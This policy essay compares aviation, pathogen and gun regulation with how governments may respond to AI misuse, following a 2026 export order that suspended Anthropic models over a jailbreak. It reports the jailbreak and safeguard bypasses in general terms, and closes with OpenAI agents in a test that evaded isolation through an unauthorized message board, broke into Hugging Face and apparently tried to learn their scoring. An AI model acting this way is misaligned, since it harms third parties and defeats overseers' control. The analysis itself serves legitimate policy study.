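Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not US permanent residents.

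Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Collecting every subscriber's passport would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model through software that another company has built on it. An American firm's coding tool might send Anthropic requests from employees in ten countries.

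### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

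David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

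The public evidence favors Anthropic on this narrow question, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The government had a better argument about the abilities behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so even a minor bypass of its safeguards might suggest that a worse one was possible. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But these concerns applied equally on June 9, when the government let the release go ahead.

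### The argument over the order

Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the administration would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

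Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release. Days earlier, Amodei had called for such a power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favoritism, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

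Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by arguing that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. The warnings probably explain why officials reacted so strongly to a small jailbreak. They don't show that the order was justified, because Anthropic had also said that Fable's safeguards kept the dangerous abilities from the public, and the dispute was over whether they did. If admitting a danger invites a ban, other companies may admit less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

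The feud with the Pentagon makes the government's motives harder to judge. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had also said that using software over the internet was not an export.

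Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the similar point that a user sees Fable's answers but never its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

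### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. The decision replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of trusted organizations, much as the TSA relied on "known shippers" for air cargo. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

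Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned for users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had made or promised several changes:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. This blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.
- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.
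- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. The score depends on four things:

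| Factor | What makes a jailbreak more severe |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain scores CJS-0, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but it would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

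That jailbreak would probably also score zero, based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. The scale's weakness is that it measures danger relative to whatever else is available. If several companies released equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one of them could score low because attackers could use the others.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government itself reproduce and assess reported jailbreaks, then choose a response that matches its findings. The options range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with limiting access to users with verified identities in between. In June, Anthropic could not have introduced identity checks for everyone within hours, so it had few options between a patch and a shutdown.

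### An access control that worked as a ban

The order was written as an access control that barred foreigners from using the models but not Americans. In practice it was a temporary capability limit, and it kept Fable offline for much longer than the two days that the government grounded the airlines in 2001.

Officials may have intended that result. Before issuing the order, they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and the order had that effect. Export law let them act the same day, without a new statute or a public rulemaking. A government that wants to stop a technology may therefore use a rule about who can have it, because it already has that power.

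If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept Fable and foreigners might have waited longer for it. The shutdown hurt American customers and threatened confidence in the US AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Identity systems could therefore make access controls last longer by sparing Americans, whose complaints matter most to Congress. Nationality checks would still have given poor protection, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and a foreign spy could have borrowed an American's account.

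The dispute ended in hardening and testing, but this is weak evidence about what would follow a mass-casualty attack. Nobody had died, and the order responded to a reported weakness that engineers could fix in two weeks. Officials could then say they had dealt with it.

RUSI describes the episode as securitization, because the question of who may use advanced AI moved out of open politics. The order was an exceptional measure, as the theory expects, but the government did not first persuade an audience that it was necessary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

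### The voluntary system afterward

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with advanced abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release.

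The executive order's process is also less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process. Lutnick withdrew the June order, but the government can still threaten to issue another.

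## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI break down?

The June order took effect within hours because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. This is probably the most important difference between aircraft and AI, and it makes identity checks much less effective, though not necessarily less likely to be introduced.

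AI also improves faster than aircraft, its role in an attack is harder to prove, and the countries that lead in it are rivals. Each difference changes what we can predict from the aviation precedent. Government responses to other attacks provide a further test, because some involved vetting people and others involved banning weapons.

### Downloads have no checkpoint

Airline passengers in the United States go through checkpoints at about 440 airports, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can copy, alter and run it privately without the developer knowing.

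How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

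Others have made similar comparisons for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from CAISI, the institute's American counterpart. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

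| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |

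The gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that the British institute measured for most of 2025. The gap in general ability shows less sign of a trend. A leading open-weight model in 2024 was 71 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

The gap between open and closed models may be even smaller in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological know-how and troubleshooting. But two models can perform more similarly on a test than in a laboratory, and OpenAI reported that even versions of the open model it had deliberately retrained for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability.

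Congress gave the TSA a year to put federal screeners in airports. If Congress gave an agency a year to set up identity checks on AI users, people could probably download a model as capable as the attacker's before the checks began. From then on, the checks would limit access only to capabilities developed in the most recent few months.

A few months of restricted access can still be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricting Claude Mythos Preview let Anthropic's trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities, arrived within five months. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had also restricted access briefly, letting vetted security partners test the model for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity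 Gains*.

Hardening models doesn't fill the gap either. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but the British institute also found that safeguards were little obstacle when it tested other open-weight models.

It is less clear how much harm has followed. After a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered a long-standing defense of open models but thought the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working.

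Open weights complicate the prediction because Congress could respond to them in two ways. It could accept identity checks that cover only hosted models, or it could stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. A ban on publishing would be closer to a capability limit than to an access control, because it would restrict what developers may release to anyone.

### Aircraft stay the same and models improve

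An airliner today is about as dangerous in a hijacker's hands as it was in 2001, so a cockpit door installed in 2003 still works. AI models change much faster. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that two closed models had scored 171 by October, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

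This makes rules go out of date. Suppose Congress had passed a law in April that restricted any model about as capable as Mythos Preview. By autumn it would have covered the newest hosted models and arguably GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. Congress would have to either keep raising the threshold or let an agency do it, much as it let the head of the TSA issue urgent security rules.

The steady improvement of AI models also strengthens the case for limiting their capabilities. After September 11, officials could assume that the next hijacked airliner would be no more destructive than the last, but after an AI-assisted attack they could not assume the same about the next model. A limit would also hold back the tools available to defenders, so it would sacrifice some security as well as convenience, but that argument would be hard to make in the weeks after many people had died.

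### Did AI help the attacker?

Evidence of AI's role in an attack can emerge slowly. In November 2025, a bomb killed people near the Red Fort in New Delhi. The following July, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that tracks terrorists' use of technology. The group had concluded that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion.

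Uncertainty about AI's role in an attack can last for months. Seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) still referred only to the chatbot's "possible role". By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). In another Canadian case, described in ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, police alleged that a teenager had used AI in possibly planning a school attack, but the details remain secret.

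Tech Against Terrorism links AI to more than 30 publicly known violent plots or attacks and more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. The total doesn't show that the attackers needed AI, because some could have found the same information with a search engine. The deaths were also spread over many cases, so they lack the suddenness that Birkland thought gave a focusing event its power.

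Evidence of AI's role is more likely to surface when the attacker used a hosted model, because the provider may have kept the conversations. A model on the attacker's own computer leaves records only there. Hosted models could therefore get more than their share of the blame, which would favor identity checks. But investigators do sometimes identify an open-weight model. After hackers breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, public reports said they had used a tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

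Congress might also act on suspicion. Federal investigators posing as ordinary users have already persuaded four popular chatbots to help plan attacks (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). After a real attack, many people would find it plausible that a chatbot had helped, even without proof. On balance, though, disputed evidence makes any AI-specific response slower and less likely than the response to the hijackings.

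### Rival countries and the House chairs' report

Almost every country, including China, belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. The agency required reinforced cockpit doors on larger passenger planes from November 2003, seven months after the American deadline. The United States could also refuse entry to foreign flights that did not meet its security rules, so American airlines did not have to compete with foreign airlines that ignored them.

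AI has no counterpart to aviation's international standards body, and the United States can't stop people from downloading a foreign model the way it can refuse entry to a foreign plane. At least seven Chinese developers make capable models and release their weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS. Allies do cooperate on testing, and Britain and the United States jointly evaluated a Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But while governments can learn from a test how dangerous a model is, testing doesn't stop anyone from downloading it.

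This rivalry makes action against Chinese models more likely and a purely domestic capability limit less likely, because opponents would argue that such a limit handed China the lead.

Two Republican committee chairs have already proposed such action. On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report, announced in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), draws on classified briefings and on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

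The report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones. It compares them to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion program to remove. Models would be harder to find than that equipment, because a company can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into other products. The chairs say that a user can spend a few thousand dollars on computing to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which a US agency judged the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

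The chairs warn that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for the same model, GLM-5.3, but much of the difference comes from timing. The chairs rely on Anthropic's comparison from September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, while Barry's estimate dates from late October.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. Congress or federal agencies would:

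- support an American effort to build open-weight models;
- set a standard for where models come from, and have companies list the models inside their products;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- test Chinese models systematically.

The report also calls for sharing information about threats, penalizing companies that copy American models illicitly and working with allies on lasting rules.

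The measures Smalley lists would not prevent a terrorist from downloading a model. They mostly concern what companies and agencies use, which makes sense because the chairs worry about dependence on China as well as misuse. But the chairs' first recommendation would increase the supply of models that people can use without an identity check. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If an attacker used one of those models, the bill's supporters in Congress would have to explain why they had encouraged it.

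China could itself reduce the supply. The chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, though restrictions would not affect copies people already have.

### Vetting after the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters are the closest comparison from the same country and year. Someone mailed the first a week after the hijackings. Dangerous bacteria are like open-weight models in that anyone with a small sample and some skill can grow more.

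Congress had started regulating dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a white supremacist ordered plague bacteria by mail. But the rules covered only shipments, so a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to tell anyone.

The USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain people to possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the government said sponsored terrorism. In June 2002, about nine months after the first letters, President Bush signed a broader law. It works as follows:

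1. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen registers with the government and explains how it will secure it.
2. Everyone who will have access submits fingerprints and personal details.
3. The FBI checks these against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. It can flag a person whom the government reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism, much the same test as for the watchlist.
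4. Approval lasts a limited time, and then the person must apply again.

Laboratories had until November 2003 to comply fully. The law is an access control, since it lets approved scientists work with the pathogens and leaves the pathogens as dangerous as before. It burdened researchers, but federal spending on biodefense research grew many times over, as did the number of people learning to handle dangerous pathogens. In this respect the outcome closely resembles aviation's.

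When Congress acted after the 2001 anthrax letters, it knew what they contained but not who had sent them. The FBI did not publicly identify the Army scientist it blamed until 2008. If someone used AI to design a disease, officials would learn of the disease long before they learned that AI was involved. They might therefore tighten rules for laboratories and DNA sellers first, and perhaps never regulate AI.

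The pathogen rules have also influenced proposals for AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models' biological skills. It discusses keeping the riskiest abilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, while giving accredited researchers access to them after know-your-customer checks.

### Bans after Port Arthur and Christchurch

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. Twelve days later, the Australian government and the states agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and pump-action shotguns, with narrow exceptions. Remaining gun owners needed a license, a registered gun and a "genuine reason" to own it, and self-defense did not count. The government bought back about 640,000 guns and paid for them with a temporary tax. The ban had been discussed for years. In 1987 the premier of New South Wales, Barrie Unsworth,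 had predicted that it would take a massacre in Tasmania to get gun reform.

New Zealand acted even faster. On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons, and an order restricted sales that same day while Parliament prepared a law. Parliament passed the law in April by 119 votes to 1, and by the end of the year the government had bought back more than 56,000 guns. This proposal, too, was available before the attack, because an official review had recommended banning such weapons in 1997.

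| Attack | Main response | Time from attack to law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 11, 2001 | Screening of passengers and bags | 10 weeks |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Vetting of laboratories and scientists | 9 months |
| Port Arthur, 1996 | Ban on most semi-automatic long guns | Agreement in 12 days, state laws over about two years |
| Christchurch, 2019 | Ban on most semi-automatic guns | 4 weeks |

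Governments introduced the bans faster than the vetting. A ban is simpler to write because a government can forbid a type of gun without first deciding how to vet millions of people. New Zealand also decided to register all guns, but the registry did not open until 2023.

### What separates vetting from bans?

The best explanation seems to be whether legitimate users have a good substitute. A hunter who gives up a semi-automatic rifle can usually manage with a bolt-action one. Someone who needs to cross the country in a day has no substitute for an airliner, and a scientist who studies anthrax needs anthrax. Smallpox fits too. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to possess the virus without the health secretary's authority, and almost no researchers needed it.

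By this test, AI may be closer to guns than to aircraft. Many people who lost access to the newest model could still use last year's for their emails and most of their code. Some users, such as security researchers and scientists, would lose more. A government could limit the capability of the models available to the public and let these users have stronger ones after vetting.

Failed vetting may be another reason governments ban things, but it doesn't reliably lead to a ban, and bans can happen without it. The Christchurch gunman had a firearms license, which weakened any argument for relying on licenses, but the Port Arthur gunman had none. When the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case turned out to work at a government laboratory, the United States responded with more vetting. It now requires laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens to assess their staff's suitability and keep monitoring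 them. An attacker who had passed an AI company's identity check would still strengthen the case for a ban.

The country could matter more than the technology. Both cases of vetting come from the United States, and both bans come from countries with much weaker gun lobbies and no constitutional right to own a gun. American gun policy supports this explanation. In 1993 Congress required background checks on people who buy guns from dealers, and the checks are still in force. The next year it banned many semi-automatic weapons, but the ban expired under a sunset clause in 2004. After the Las Vegas shooting of 2017, the Trump administration reinterpreted an old law to ban bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2024. Courts could also strike down an AI order based on a stretched reading of export law.

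Gun owners have a constitutional argument that AI users mostly lack, although publishing a model's weights may count as protected speech. The industry's power is probably a better basis for comparison. Australia and New Zealand imported most of their guns, so their bans threatened few manufacturing jobs. The leading hosted models are American, and their makers would fight a ban. Chinese open-weight models are imports, which makes them easier to ban.

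Enforcement would be much harder for AI models than for guns, however, because someone who deleted a model could have kept another copy. For the same reason, no government could buy back models as it could rifles.

### How the analogy could still hold

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category as aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens because, in the worst case, any of them could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega therefore bases a proposal for AI on existing rules in the other three fields. AI companies would have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate a response, investigate and require all relevant companies to fix the weakness behind the incident.

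The shared danger is a good reason to copy procedures from aviation, but it doesn't predict how far a government will restrict a technology. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down without killing anyone. Companies finished many plants that they had already started, but federal regulators did not approve the construction of another reactor until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason, because high costs were discouraging orders before it happened. Still, nuclear power would have been a poor guide in 2001 to how the government would treat aviation, and aviation could be an equally poor guide to how governments will treat AI.

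A better argument is that an attacker using AI could be screened at more points than it seems. If each of GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters takes up one byte, the model needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as a good laptop has. Many users would have to rent computers from a cloud provider, which could ask who they are. A patient attacker could instead buy the equipment, or use a smaller model that needs much less memory. But they might still have to order DNA or chemicals from a supplier that checks its customers.

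The strongest argument is political. Governments tend to regulate whatever they can reach, and a few large American companies that run hosted models are easy to reach. Congress could build on existing identity checks, and most users could keep their chatbots. Experts would easily see the gaps, but aviation security had large gaps too. In 2003 the TSA was searching every passenger, but most cargo on passenger planes flew without a physical check.

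## Would a crackdown stop at identity checks or limit what AI can do?

A crackdown probably wouldn't stop at identity checks, because members of Congress have already drafted measures that go further. As of early December 2026, each of the three main bills on frontier AI would let the government block a dangerous model, and none relied mainly on checking who uses it. In 2001, by contrast, nobody had a bill ready to reduce flying. But few of the proposals would limit how capable all models may become, which would be much more drastic than blocking one model.

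### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in what a developer would have to show, and to whom, before releasing a model.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, which the sponsors turned into a bill in only seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The original bill would have let the government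 suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI, a think tank. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on.

The original bill also shows how hard it is to define which models a law should cover. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The definition would apparently have missed those models.

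Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally.

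SAFE also contains the clearest capability limit in the three bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

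Other members have proposed simpler measures. A bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned another kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of the Senate proposals to advance. A kill switch would work only on hosted models.

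None of these bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but the drafts will remain available as ready-made proposals.

### What the AI companies propose

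In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them provided the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

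Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The June 2026 order supports this, because the Commerce Department acted by letter, while the bill would require the government to prove its case in court. The bill also covers only a narrow list of dangers. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan an ordinary bombing, the bill might not let the government block the model, however many people died. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after a backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but the wording it called "not precise enough" concerned state laws.

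Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If a company would otherwise produce such a model every 120 days, adding the full wait would make the interval 180 to 210 days. Progress would slow by a third or more but not stop, which is consistent with Amodei's opposition to a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).

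OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

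perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models score lower, a limit would forbid scores below some number.

Kaplan replied on December 4, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as fixing software. A company could make a model much better at hacking this way without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan therefore expects a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem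 for any capability limit, because a regulator needs a measure that companies can't satisfy while still building what the limit is meant to prevent.

The table sorts the six proposals by their strongest provision.

| Proposal | Strongest provision | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government can block dangerous models | Capability limit, for particular models | Democratic sponsor only |
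| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Capability limit, unless developers can readily qualify | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards and bounds on growth in capabilities | Hardening and capability limit | Discussion draft, one Republican sponsor |
| Anthropic's bill | Government can block models that pose an imminent risk | Narrow capability limit | Under revision |
| Amodei's plan | Power to block training, and a wait between models | Capability limit, partly temporary | Outline |
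| OpenAI's limits | Agreed ceilings that rise as safeguards improve | Capability limit | Proposal to other companies |

Much of these proposals is testing and reporting, which doesn't restrict AI by itself. Requiring approval before release is also hard to classify, because its effect depends on whether developers can comply. The FAA has to certify every new airliner design, but few people consider that a limit on aviation, because manufacturers know how to meet the standard. If AI developers could do the same, MONITOR would mostly force them to harden their models, but if no one could make a sufficiently capable model safe, it would block that model's release.

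A testing requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted about an earlier OpenAI blueprint. An understaffed regulator would have to either approve models without adequate testing or delay them, and the delays would in effect limit AI capabilities without Congress ever having debated such a limit.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

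Several of these proposals respond to loss of control more than to misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by the research group METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn mainly how OpenAI scored the test.

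An identity check would not have helped, because the agents were working for OpenAI and no outsider had asked them to attack anyone. The natural responses are better containment, closer monitoring, and limits on what companies may build or run before they can control it.

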